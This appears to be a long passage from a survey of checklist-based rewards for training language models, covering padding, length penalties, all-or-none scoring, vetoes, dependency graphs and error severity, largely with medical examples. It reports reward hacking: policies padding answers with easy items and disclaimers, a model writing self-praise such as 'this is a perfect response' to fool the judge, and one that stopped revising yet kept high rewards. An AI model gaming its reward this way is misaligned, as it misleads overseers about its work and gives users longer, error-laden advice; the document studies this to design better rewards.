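To explain the result, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 items from the lists by whether the judge must check for the presence or absence of something in an answer. Presence items held 90.2 percent of the weight and absence items 8.6 percent, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence items the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence items it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

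Longer answers also contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with success on presence items, so the number of false claims rose because the policy wrote more sentences, not because its error rate increased. The number still matters, because correct sentences elsewhere in an answer don't protect a patient who acts on a false one.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this part of their evidence is correlational. They did not train a model on lists with more absence items, and they ran each setup only once. The damage could instead come from adding items up, whatever is on the list. The reversal in preferences is also less neutral than it looks, because the judges without a checklist were instructed to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which is the trade-off in question. No human readers compared the answers.

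The figures also suggest that giving absence items more weight would not help. On the existing lists, the trained model gains 14.9 points on presence items and loses 2 on absence items. If each type carried half the weight, its score would still rise by more than 6 points out of 100. Scores on the absence items barely fell even though the panel saw quality drop, so the lists would need different absence items, including some that penalize padding.

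Lists can be more balanced. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's physician-written lists to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, counts 12,218 of the 41,180 items, or 30 percent, as covering content to avoid. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, absence items hold 22.5 percent of HealthBench's weight. They also found that the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts, against 1.02 on their own. The better-balanced lists can't explain the smaller drop, because the model had never trained on them and the judges who gave the ratings did not see them. The difference must come from the prompts and answers.

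### Repairing a list before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the missing items before a policy can exploit their absence. In one of their examples, a question about the capital of France, a list that checks only for "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia.

The RubricArmor method starts with a list written by a language model. Another model then attacks it by writing an answer that should pass every item despite a serious defect. The attack counts only if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect matters. A repair model then rewrites the list. The method accepts the new version if the bad answer loses points on it and a reviewer finds that the valid items remain. This process can repeat for up to seven rounds, with each attack aimed at the latest version.

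The researchers first used the lists to pick the better of two existing answers, with every item carrying equal weight. Unrepaired lists were right 70.1 percent of the time, the best rival method 74.0 percent, and repaired lists 77.1 percent. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing out the bad answer, and some of those repairs apparently penalized good answers. The researchers then trained three models on 2,000 user requests. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

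| Model | Before training | Unrepaired lists | Repaired lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.62% | 18.18% | 24.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.93% | 30.24% | 33.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95% | 41.73% | 42.43% |

This is the best evidence here for fuller lists, because the repaired lists used the same yes/no flags and equal weights as the unrepaired ones. The benefit was large for the smallest model and slight for Qwen3-4B. The results were also corrected for length, so the models didn't win by writing more. But the study didn't measure anything equivalent to the exploitation rate, so its evidence that repair reduces gaming is indirect.

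The repaired lists were hardly longer than the originals (on one benchmark the average rose from 4.36 items to 4.66), so most repairs must have reworded or replaced items. Accuracy leveled off after the early rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped finding defects that led to a repair. The final lists may still have had defects, because they failed to pick the better answer in almost a quarter of comparisons (counting ties as half), and a policy in training samples far more answers than an attacker with seven attempts. Other researchers remove items at random during training for this reason, whereas RubricArmor doesn't change the list once training starts.

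### Charging for length

Padding is one fault that a program can measure without any judge. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark in the HealthBench family, therefore adjusts each answer's score for its length:

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives c, the deduction per character, as 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ for HealthBench Professional and 7.84 × 10⁻⁵ for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, an extra 500 characters lower the score by about 1.5 points on Professional and 3.9 on Hard. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares medical benchmarks, applies the adjustment to each answer and clips only the final average, so a long answer with nothing correct can score below zero and pull the average down.

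The adjustment can reverse a ranking. The raw scores for KMed-31B in this table are estimates worked back from its adjusted scores and average lengths.

| Benchmark and model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, KMed-31B | 4,100 characters | about 42 | 25.3 |
| Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 characters | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Professional, KMed-31B | 4,400 characters | about 50 | 43.1 |
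| Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 characters | 62.4 | 59.1 |

On Hard, KMed-31B is slightly ahead before the adjustment and 16 points behind after it. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview also reports adjusted scores. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which tracks published results, lists a raw score of 55.6 for that model, an average length of 1,764 characters and an adjusted score of 57.0.

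The size of the length penalty can determine whether training appears to have worked. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, training raised the HealthBench score by 9.6 points and added 1,377 characters to the average answer. The penalty rate for HealthBench Professional would subtract 4.0 points for that extra length, leaving more than half of the gain. The rate for HealthBench Hard would subtract 10.8 points, more than the whole gain. Both rates are for other sets of questions, so neither is the right one for these answers, but a developer would have to choose some rate.

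As part of a training reward, the length penalty would discourage text that earns no points but would hardly affect items that a short sentence can satisfy. In the fever case, a 60-character sentence on light clothing adds 14 points out of 100, and the penalty for it would be less than half a point, even at the higher rate. The penalty also depends only on length, so a necessary warning reduces the score as much as a digression of the same length.

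### When some of the work goes unmeasured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model this problem with an employer who wants several kinds of work from one person but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so an employer who offers a weak bonus, or none, still gets some work done.

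A simple case of the model has one kind of work that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. An extra unit of measured work is worth v to the employer, but it displaces d units of unmeasured work, each worth u. Its net value is therefore v − du, and this is also the best bonus per unit:

best bonus = v − d × u

If measured and unmeasured work are each worth 1 per unit, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 0.5 per unit. If the unmeasured work is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero. If doing more measured work increases the unmeasured work, the bonus should be higher than the value of the measured work alone. In the full model, noisy measurement also lowers the best bonus, because pay then depends partly on luck and workers dislike risk.

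GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so halving every score doesn't weaken the reward. A developer who wants a weaker reward would have to train for fewer steps, penalize the policy more for moving away from the original model, or mix in a reward for something else. The results with the weak judge support stopping early, since HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and then fell. With the strong judge they didn't fall in this way, but HealthBench is also a checklist and may miss the same things.

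The comparison with a worker is imperfect because a teacher has a fixed number of hours, while a model can write another sentence with almost no extra compute. Every added sentence makes the answer longer, so the trade-off with conciseness is unavoidable, but a model could in principle avoid the trade-off with correctness by adding only true sentences.

In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, which kept the training settings the same, better checking partly protected even the qualities that the lists left out. This is the opposite of what could happen under the model if a developer measured the listed items more accurately and trained harder on them as a result. By GPT-5.4's ratings without the checklist, overall medical quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The weak judge also gave credit for text that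 met no item, and medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with it, compared with 2.8 times with the strong judge. The trained model still lost most comparisons with the untrained one in all four runs.

### Whether a list of errors can be complete

Holmström and Milgrom's problem would disappear if the list covered everything that matters. A designer can come close to listing the content an answer should include, because a parent with a feverish baby, for example, needs a limited number of facts. But the number of possible errors is unlimited. Adding "places Paris in Europe" to the list covers one false statement about Paris, but the next answer can still put the city on the wrong river.

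The alternative to listing specific errors is a general item, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", which covers every factual error, including those nobody has thought of. But the judge must check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than finding a particular sentence. Such items held only 3.6 percent of the weight in the lists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, and the trained model met 39 percent of them. Because the item is a single yes/no flag, false statements after the first add no further penalty under this item.

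General wording also leaves the judge more to interpret. Shan and Shao report that scores for broad qualities such as helpfulness agree only moderately with human consensus (Kendall's τ of 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement), even when each score level is described. They also describe a training method whose items became more specific as the policy improved, from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to a statement that the answer is 144. The specific item is far easier to check, but it applies only to that problem and won't catch a mistake elsewhere in the solution.

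Adding more absence items also has a drawback, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to say less. An answer that only tells the worried parent to seek urgent care commits none of the listed errors, however long the list is. That may be the best answer for a two-month-old with a fever, but a parent who asks how to care for an older child with a mild cold needs an answer that does more than avoid errors.

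## The case for requirements that must be met together

Gunjal and colleagues told the language models writing their checklists that, for an Essential item, "omission invalidates the response". Yet under their fixed weights, an answer that omits an Essential item loses only that item's points. Defenders of joint requirements argue that some requirements can't be traded against others, so an answer that misses one should also lose the credit that depends on it. Good advice about clothing is of little use to a parent who isn't told to take their baby to hospital tonight. The designer decides how much credit depends on the missed item, from a few related items to the whole score.

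### All-or-none measurement in medicine

American quality measures check whether patients receive recommended steps of care, and the simplest way to summarize the results is to average the share of steps completed. Nolan and Berwick (2006) argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for counting only the patients who received every step that applied to them. Under this measure, a patient who receives four of five steps counts the same as one who receives none.

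Suppose a treatment has five steps and staff complete each one 90 percent of the time. The average completion rate is 90 percent, but if the steps are independent, only about 59 percent of patients (0.9⁵) get all five. Raising every step to 95 percent increases the average by 5 points and the share of patients who get all five by 18 points, to 77 percent.

Real steps are rarely independent, so two hospitals that both complete an average of 90 percent of five steps can have different all-or-none rates. If the same tenth of patients misses every step at one hospital, its rate is 90 percent. If no patient at the other misses more than one step, its rate is 50 percent, which means half of its patients have a gap in their care.

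In a reply to critics later that year, *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006) emphasized the organization rather than the individual doctor. It says that "trying harder is not the answer" and that bundling measures makes flaws in the system easier to see. To reach 95 percent on the bundle, a hospital needs standing orders, alarms and someone whose job is to check, because reminding staff to be careful isn't enough.

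All-or-none scoring is less useful at the bottom of the scale, because a doctor who always does four steps out of five and one who does none both score zero. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) compared all-or-none scores with weighted averages on records of diabetes care. They note that partial credit puts care on a continuum and lets researchers identify unusually poor performers.

### The US sepsis bundle

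The best-known application is SEP-1, a measure of care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs US public health insurance for older people, introduced it in October 2015. Within three hours, staff must measure the patient's lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), take blood cultures before giving antibiotics, and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Some patients also need a large volume of fluid, drugs to raise their blood pressure, or a second lactate test. A case passes only if staff complete every step that applies, so a team that gives antibiotics within ten minutes but forgets a required second lactate test fails, just like a team that gives no antibiotics.

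Testing increased much more than treatment did. Rhee and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2021) studied about 117,000 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. The share tested for lactate rose from 55 percent in late 2013 to 77 percent in late 2017, with a jump when SEP-1 began. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also grew, but it had been growing before SEP-1. The rate of death or discharge to hospice did not change. Barbash and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2021) found a similar pattern in 11 hospitals of one health system. Lactate testing rose by 24 percentage points, antibiotics and fluids within three hours rose by 3 to 5 points, and deaths stayed the same.

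Defenders of SEP-1 can cite a 2022 study in *CHEST* by Townsend and colleagues, which compared matched Medicare patients. Of those who received the whole bundle, 21.8 percent died within 30 days, compared with 27.5 percent of the rest. But the bundle is easier to complete for patients with obvious sepsis than for patients with a confusing illness, and matching on recorded data may not remove that difference. The studies of what happened when the rule took effect are better evidence about the rule.

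A joint requirement such as SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure, stops a hospital from making up for late antibiotics with extra tests, but it doesn't show which steps save lives. Under SEP-1, staff who skip a test of doubtful value lose credit for the whole case, whereas an average would lower their score only slightly.

### Writing standards in English primary schools

England tried a similar rule in 2016. Under the government's interim framework, teachers judged whether an 11-year-old was working towards the expected standard in writing, at it, or at greater depth. To award a standard, they needed evidence that the pupil consistently met every statement listed under it. The statements for the expected standard covered how well pupils shaped their writing for its readers, along with spelling, handwriting and a range of punctuation.

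Teachers called this "secure fit", in contrast to the earlier "best fit", and many objected. A pupil who wrote lively, well-organized stories could miss the standard because of poor spelling, which was especially hard on pupils with dyslexia. Others complained that lessons had come to focus on checking for required features, since a missing semicolon could now count against a pupil as much as a missing plot.

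The government's revised framework for the 2017–18 school year put more emphasis on composition. Pupils still normally had to meet every statement, but teachers could use their discretion when a particular weakness would otherwise prevent an accurate judgment of the pupil's writing overall. Under the original rule, strengths elsewhere could not make up for failing any statement, and hardly anyone thought this was right for handwriting. Discretion fixed this by letting teachers weigh one quality against another again, which a fixed rule is supposed to avoid.

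### Grouping items in ProRubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the idea to groups of items within a list. Its method, ProRubric, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and its checklist and sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the phases of the work. For an urgent medical question, these are ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests, and deciding where the patient should go.
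2. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph on what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.
3. Each group gets the summed weight of its items, with minus signs dropped. A penalty of −4 for a wrong dose becomes a requirement worth 4 points to avoid one.
4. During training, the judge reads the paragraphs and gives one yes or no per group. The score is the weight of the groups that pass, divided by the total weight.

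The first three steps happen once, before training, and the training algorithm stays the same.

For the car accident prompt described earlier, ProRubric turns 32 items into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent evaluation or treats the situation as non-urgent. It also fails if the answer leaves out advice not to eat or drink, so an answer can lose all 59 points for one small omission.

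Trade-offs between groups remain possible, as the paper acknowledges. An answer that never sends the crash victim to hospital can still earn the other 174 of 233 points, for a score of 0.75. The group on possible causes is worth twice as much as the emergency group because a group's weight depends partly on how many items the original list happened to have on that subject.

The choice of groups matters too, as the fever example shows. Suppose one group contains urgent care and signs of dehydration, and the other contains the remaining advice. The designer still has to decide where to put the wrong dose, which could go with home care because of its topic or with urgent care because of its danger.

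| Answer | Plain sum | Dose grouped with home care | Dose grouped with urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Long answer, no urgent care | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Full answer, wrong dose | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

When the dose is in the home-care group, the long answer scores higher, even though it never mentions urgent care. Moving one item to another group puts the short answer first. A clause that failed the home-care group whenever an answer offered home care in place of urgent care would also help, because the long answer would then score zero under the first grouping. But if the designer had put "take the temperature correctly" in the urgent-care group, the short answer would score zero under both groupings.

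### What an item pays inside a group

Grouping replaces the plain sum's fixed rate per item with one that depends on the rest of the group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives it on the simplifying assumption that the policy meets each item independently of the others:

rate for an item = (group's weight ÷ total weight) × probability that the answer meets every other item in the group

Suppose a group of two items holds 40 percent of the points, awarded only when both are met, and the policy meets the easy item 90 percent of the time and the hard one 10 percent of the time. Under a plain sum with equal weights, one more percentage point of success on either item would raise the expected score by 0.2 points out of 100. In the group, a percentage point on the easy item raises it by 0.04 and one on the hard item by 0.36. Within any group, a percentage point gained on the item that the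 policy meets least often raises the expected score most. This is the strongest argument for grouping, because it corrects the fault that makes policies collect easy items, without requiring designers to estimate how hard each item is.

The researchers checked these incentives before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing an answer moved each reward by about 1 point.

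| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping stopped answers from earning points for name-dropping, and the failure clauses penalized the needless test. Deleting the key recommendation, the fault that joint requirements are meant to punish, still lowered the score very little. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups, and a failed group could not lose any more points. In training, ProRubric recovered some, but not all, of the quality lost under the plain sum.

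### Veto items

A designer who wants no trade-offs at all on an item can let it cancel the whole score. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes this feature in Rubric Anchors, a 2025 training method in which failing a critical dimension overrides the reward from all the others. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, write the rule as a product:

reward = plain score × v₁ × v₂ × …

Each v is 1 if the answer respects a veto item and 0 if it doesn't. In the fever case, with vetoes on missing urgent care and on a wrong dose, the short answer keeps its 0.50 and the other two get zero. A doctor would probably rank them the same way. Li and colleagues use vetoes only for items that forbid a particular trick, and they add these items when the best-scoring answer appears to be gaming the list.

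Other methods differ in how much of the score one failure affects. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, removes credit for both the final answer and the checklist when a pitfall is confirmed. In *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, a response that breaks a strict item gets a penalty score for that dimension only, and the other dimensions still count.

Like any yes/no flag, a veto ignores the size of an error. Once it has failed an answer, further errors carry no penalty, so an answer that recommends an overdose scores the same if it also recommends a harmful home remedy. Vetoes therefore suit faults that make an answer worthless however small they are, and a slightly wrong dose may not be such a fault.

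*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) bases the reward on a measure other than the checklist and uses the checklist only as a gate, which accepts or rejects a whole set of sampled answers. The policy therefore can't raise its reward by satisfying an extra easy item. Without this gate, a model trained to revise paragraphs sometimes stopped revising them and still earned high rewards. The gate rejected between 7 and 20 percent of sets, depending on the task, and training returned to those prompts later.

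### Prerequisites and false credit

Groups and vetoes treat their items symmetrically, but often only one item depends on the other. Explaining why a fever is urgent in a two-month-old is worth little if the answer never recommends urgent care, while the recommendation is useful without the explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false credit* for points an item adds when the condition that gives it value is missing. Penalties can be false in the same way, as when an answer that gives no medical advice loses points for lacking a medical disclaimer.

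Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph for each checklist, with arrows from a condition to the items that depend on it. An arrow can mark a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite, or an *activation*, where the dependent item applies only if the condition holds. If the condition is absent, the dependent item keeps 60, 20 or 0 percent of its credit, respectively. Because the judge gives each item a score between 0 and 1, GEAR applies the discount in proportion:

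adjusted score = judge's score × (c + (1 − c) × r)

Here c is the adjusted score of the condition and r is the share of credit an item keeps when the condition is not met at all. Suppose the judge gives the explanation 0.9 but "seek urgent care" only 0.1. With a strong prerequisite (r = 0.2), the explanation's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If an item has several conditions, its score is discounted for each one. The adjusted scores then go into the usual weighted sum.

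Lv and colleagues trained two models with each of three methods, the plain sum, GEAR and strict gating. Strict gating uses the same graph as GEAR but gives a dependent item no credit when its condition fails. The table shows average scores on tests of medical answers, writing and legal reasoning.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
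| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gating, the version closest to a true joint requirement, did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy judges. On 300 cases labeled by people, strict gating kept 23 percent of the credit that dependent items deserved, while GEAR kept 65 percent. GEAR still removed most of the false credit, which fell from 0.082 per case under the plain sum to 0.010.

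The gain depends on where the arrows are placed. The HealthBench score was 62.9 with the real arrows but 55.8 with arrows placed at random, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. A simpler fix also worked fairly well. When the researchers wrote each condition into the wording of the dependent item and kept the plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3. People who compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing their origin preferred GEAR's in 73 percent of the pairs that weren't ties, though they judged how well the answers fit the checklist, not whether the medicine or law was correct.

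GEAR can't discount an item for a condition that nobody listed. It also doesn't prevent an answer from making up for a missed recommendation with unrelated advice, since an item on light clothing doesn't depend on the one on urgent care unless someone adds that dependency.

### All or nothing for the whole list

The strictest reward is 1 if an answer meets every item on the checklist and 0 otherwise, so there are no weights to choose. He, Li and colleagues (2025) used it in *AdvancedIF* to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The rule suits this task because someone who asks for five to eight hikes, sorted by duration, with times in a set format, has to redo the list if any of these is wrong.

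They compared this reward with the share of items met and with an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the percentage of test answers that met every item.

| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | Developer's standing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of items met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
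| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper gives the mixture's average as 55.7, apparently repeating the figure in its first column.) All-or-nothing scoring had the best average and improved all three categories. Scoring by the share of items met scored highest by 8 points on instructions from earlier turns, but left the model worse than before on complex single requests. Such uneven results suggest a good deal of noise, and He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

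This result seems to contradict the failure of strict gating because the two tests scored answers differently. He and colleagues count only answers that meet every item, which favors a model trained on that rule. HealthBench, one of the three tests Lv and colleagues used, gives partial credit, so it favors a model that meets whichever items it can. Which result a developer should trust depends on whether a nearly complete answer is useful to the person who asked.

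### When one flag is wrong

A joint requirement gives each verdict more influence on the score, including wrong verdicts. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of the items that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a ten-item list loses an average of 5 points out of 100 when item scores are added up, but fails 40 percent of the time when all ten items must be met. He and colleagues knew their judge was imperfect and trained it on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

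A joint requirement makes wrong credit less likely. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 18 percent of the items an answer misses. If the score is a sum, the policy gains points from each of those mistakes. If the score is all or nothing, an answer that misses three items passes only if the judge makes all three mistakes, which happens in about 0.6 percent of cases if the mistakes are independent. This is an advantage because training exploits wrongly given credit more than wrongly withheld credit.

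Independence is the weak assumption here, because a policy can learn one trick that works on every item. In early runs, the model that He and colleagues trained added lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge about the whole list. The researchers then added two items to every checklist, one against self-praise and other odd additions and one against answers that break off before the end. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer that fails either item gets no credit. When the researchers removed these items, the model tended to return to its earlier tricks.

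### When nearly every answer scores zero

The most serious objection for training is that a policy can't learn from a set of answers that all fail. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues defend weighted items for this reason in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, since partial credit lets the policy learn which of several imperfect answers is better. That information was often lost in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. When the researchers merged all of a prompt's groups into one, about two thirds of the sets of eight sampled answers received identical rewards. A pass rate of 5 percent would be enough to cause this, since all eight answers in a set would then fail together 66 percent of the time.

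With five equally weighted items, a plain sum always adds 0.2 points of reward for each percentage point of improvement on one item. An all-or-nothing reward adds 0.66 points if the policy meets each of the other four items 90 percent of the time, but only 0.06 if it meets each of them 50 percent of the time. The two increases are equal at about 67 percent. Below that rate, when the policy has the most to learn, a joint requirement rewards improvement less than the sum does.

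This may explain why all-or-nothing scoring worked for Llama 4 Maverick, which met every item on half of the test prompts before training. Most sets of its answers would have contained both passes and failures. A small model given a 32-item medical list doesn't start with such a high pass rate, so its designer has to use smaller groups of items or give some credit for answers that nearly pass.

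## The case for scoring how bad each error is

Vetoes and joint requirements change how much one failure lowers the score, but they still penalize a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose equally. Supporters of graded penalties want the worse error to lower the score more, and they can borrow an argument from the economics of crime. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), George Stigler asked why societies don't give every offence the harshest penalty. Part of his answer was *marginal deterrence*, the idea that penalties have to rise with the harm to discourage offenders from doing worse. A thief who faces the same punishment for stealing five dollars as for stealing five thousand has no reason to stop at five.

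A yes/no error flag breaks this rule. A language model doesn't weigh penalties as a thief does, but the argument still applies, because training can't favor the smaller of two overdoses when both answers get the same score. This matters most for a model that can't yet get the dose right, since a smaller error is the only improvement it can make.

In the fever case, suppose the checklist deducts 1 point for a 10 percent overdose and 10 points for a tenfold one, instead of 4 for either. The short answer still earns 7 points and the long answer without urgent care still earns 9, but the full answer with the 10 percent overdose now earns 13 and the one with the tenfold overdose earns 4. The advantage of the tenfold-overdose answer falls from +0.8 under the flat flag to −1.3, so training makes that answer less likely. The long answer still beats the short one, because points for other items can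 still make up for a missing one.

### Error points in translation

Translators have well-developed schemes for scoring errors by severity. The American Translators Association's certification exam, for example, gives more error points to mistakes that damage the meaning more. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for a large study of machine translation. Professional translators highlighted the errors in each segment, roughly a sentence, and labeled each error by type and severity.

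| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Segment too garbled to mark ("non-translation") | 25 |

Three translators marked each segment, and the segment's score is the average of their totals, from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

Freitag and colleagues chose the ratio of 5 to 1 for how well it ranked translation systems, not by measuring harm. They fixed minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors (the MQM standard recommends 10), and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking was under each weight. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and one that could tell the systems apart. They also dropped the "critical" level that many MQM schemes include, because what counts as critical depends on how readers will use the text. That was sensible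 for the news articles in their study, but a designer marking medical advice would want the level back.

The example below applies these points to a line from an invented medicine leaflet, "Take half a tablet twice a day."

| Translation | Errors | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose, with five small slips of grammar and style | 5 minor | 5 |
| Fluent, but says one tablet twice a day | 1 major | 5 |
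| Fluent, but says ten tablets twice a day | 1 major | 5 |

Five minor errors count as much as one major error, so a clumsy but safe translation with five minor errors scores the same as one that doubles the dose. It also scores the same as one that multiplies the dose by twenty, because every error within a severity level carries the same penalty. Adding levels would narrow the range of errors in each, but every new boundary gives markers another place to disagree, as the three-level marks in *ResearchRubrics* showed.

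The scheme also caps the penalty for each segment. Freitag and colleagues told the translators to mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst, to keep long segments from dominating. Five major errors add up to 25 points, the same penalty as gibberish, and a sixth doesn't increase it.

The study offers only modest evidence that error points rank translations better than simple ratings of each segment from 0 to 6. Crowd workers using those ratings put one of three human translations into German in fifth place, behind two machine translations. Professional translators using the same scale ranked all three human translations highest, and the error points gave the same top three. Much of the improvement therefore came from using professionals. Marking errors is mainly useful because anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recompute the scores.

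Developers face the same choice of step sizes when they train a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. Some datasets record whether an answer is "slightly better" or "significantly better", and developers have usually assigned these labels numbers by hand, such as margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the boundaries between the levels during training. One of their training objectives adds a penalty for each boundary that a prediction falls on the wrong side of, so missing by three levels is penalized more than missing by one. The resulting models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85 percent of the time. Estimating the boundaries removes some guesswork, but they reflect how people use the labels, which may differ from how much harm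 an error does.

By 2024, researchers were already using error severity to reward translation models in training. More recent work extends the idea to image captions, web applications and other tasks, and examines more carefully what information a yes/no mark loses.

### What a pass/fail mark can't detect

Yes/no marks can hide worsening errors even from a developer who tracks how often each item passes and which items pass together, as Cole (2026) shows in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*. Cole treats each verdict as the result of a judge comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose training moves every score away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance, so that a score 2 points below ends up 3 points below. Failing answers get worse and passing answers get better, but none crosses the cutoff, so every verdict stays the same.

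If the hidden scores follow a normal distribution (the paper's "Gaussian" assumption), the share of answers that pass depends on one quantity:

share that passes = Φ((mean − cutoff) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a cutoff of 5, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the quantity in brackets is −0.5 and 31 percent pass. Stretching all distances from the cutoff by half changes the mean to 3.5 and the standard deviation to 3. The quantity is still −0.5, so 31 percent still pass. A second cutoff at 3, which separates "partly met" from "not met", reveals the change:

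| Grade | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Met (above 5) | 31% | 31% |
| Partly met (3 to 5) | 38% | 26% |
| Not met (below 3) | 31% | 43% |

The pass rate gives one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. A second cutoff gives another, so a developer can solve for both. Cole proves that, for normally distributed scores and fixed cutoffs, such a stretch can always be detected with three grades but not with yes/no marks, even by studying every pattern of agreement between items. Each item needs its own middle grade, because a stretch in any item still marked yes/no can go undetected. Adding a fourth or fifth grade does not make stretches any easier to detect.

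To check the theorem on realistic data, Cole used a judge that marked answers to mathematics and science problems on seven items, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. Cole fitted the model to these marks and then stretched one item at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases across the two subjects. With yes/no marks, stretching an item did not change the distribution of verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test with a 5 percent false alarm rate detected each stretch at least 96.5 percent of the time. This is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions, which a developer would have to estimate.

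Cole constructed these stretches, and they did not arise in ordinary training. Four searches through answers from real training runs found no harmful change that the verdicts completely hid. The cutoffs also drifted during training, although the theorem requires them to stay fixed. On HealthBench, the model of ordinary improvement predicted the marks less accurately than assuming no change. The theorem therefore shows designers of medical checklists what could go wrong but does not estimate how often it happens.

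Some changes do not show up on any scale. If training raises the score on each item in proportion to how closely that item follows overall quality, the marks look the same as if the answers had improved. A flattering style that sounds competent could have this effect. Cole built a pair of policies whose accuracy should differ by about 18 percentage points but whose three-grade marks had identical distributions. Finer grades would not separate them, because the hidden scores also have the same distribution. A developer would need outside evidence, such as an answer key, to tell them apart. Any scale with a limited number of grades also misses changes within a grade, such as when the leaflet's dose goes from double the correct amount to twenty times it.

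### Heavier penalties and saying less

Marginal deterrence gives a policy a reason to make its errors smaller, but the policy can also avoid errors by leaving things out. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) measures this trade-off in a model that writes long descriptions of images. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the points on which they differ, and checks each against the image. It then records any error on either side and how severe it is. One version of the reward is:

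reward = ½ − ½ × (model's weighted errors − reference's weighted errors) ÷ (largest weight × number of differences)

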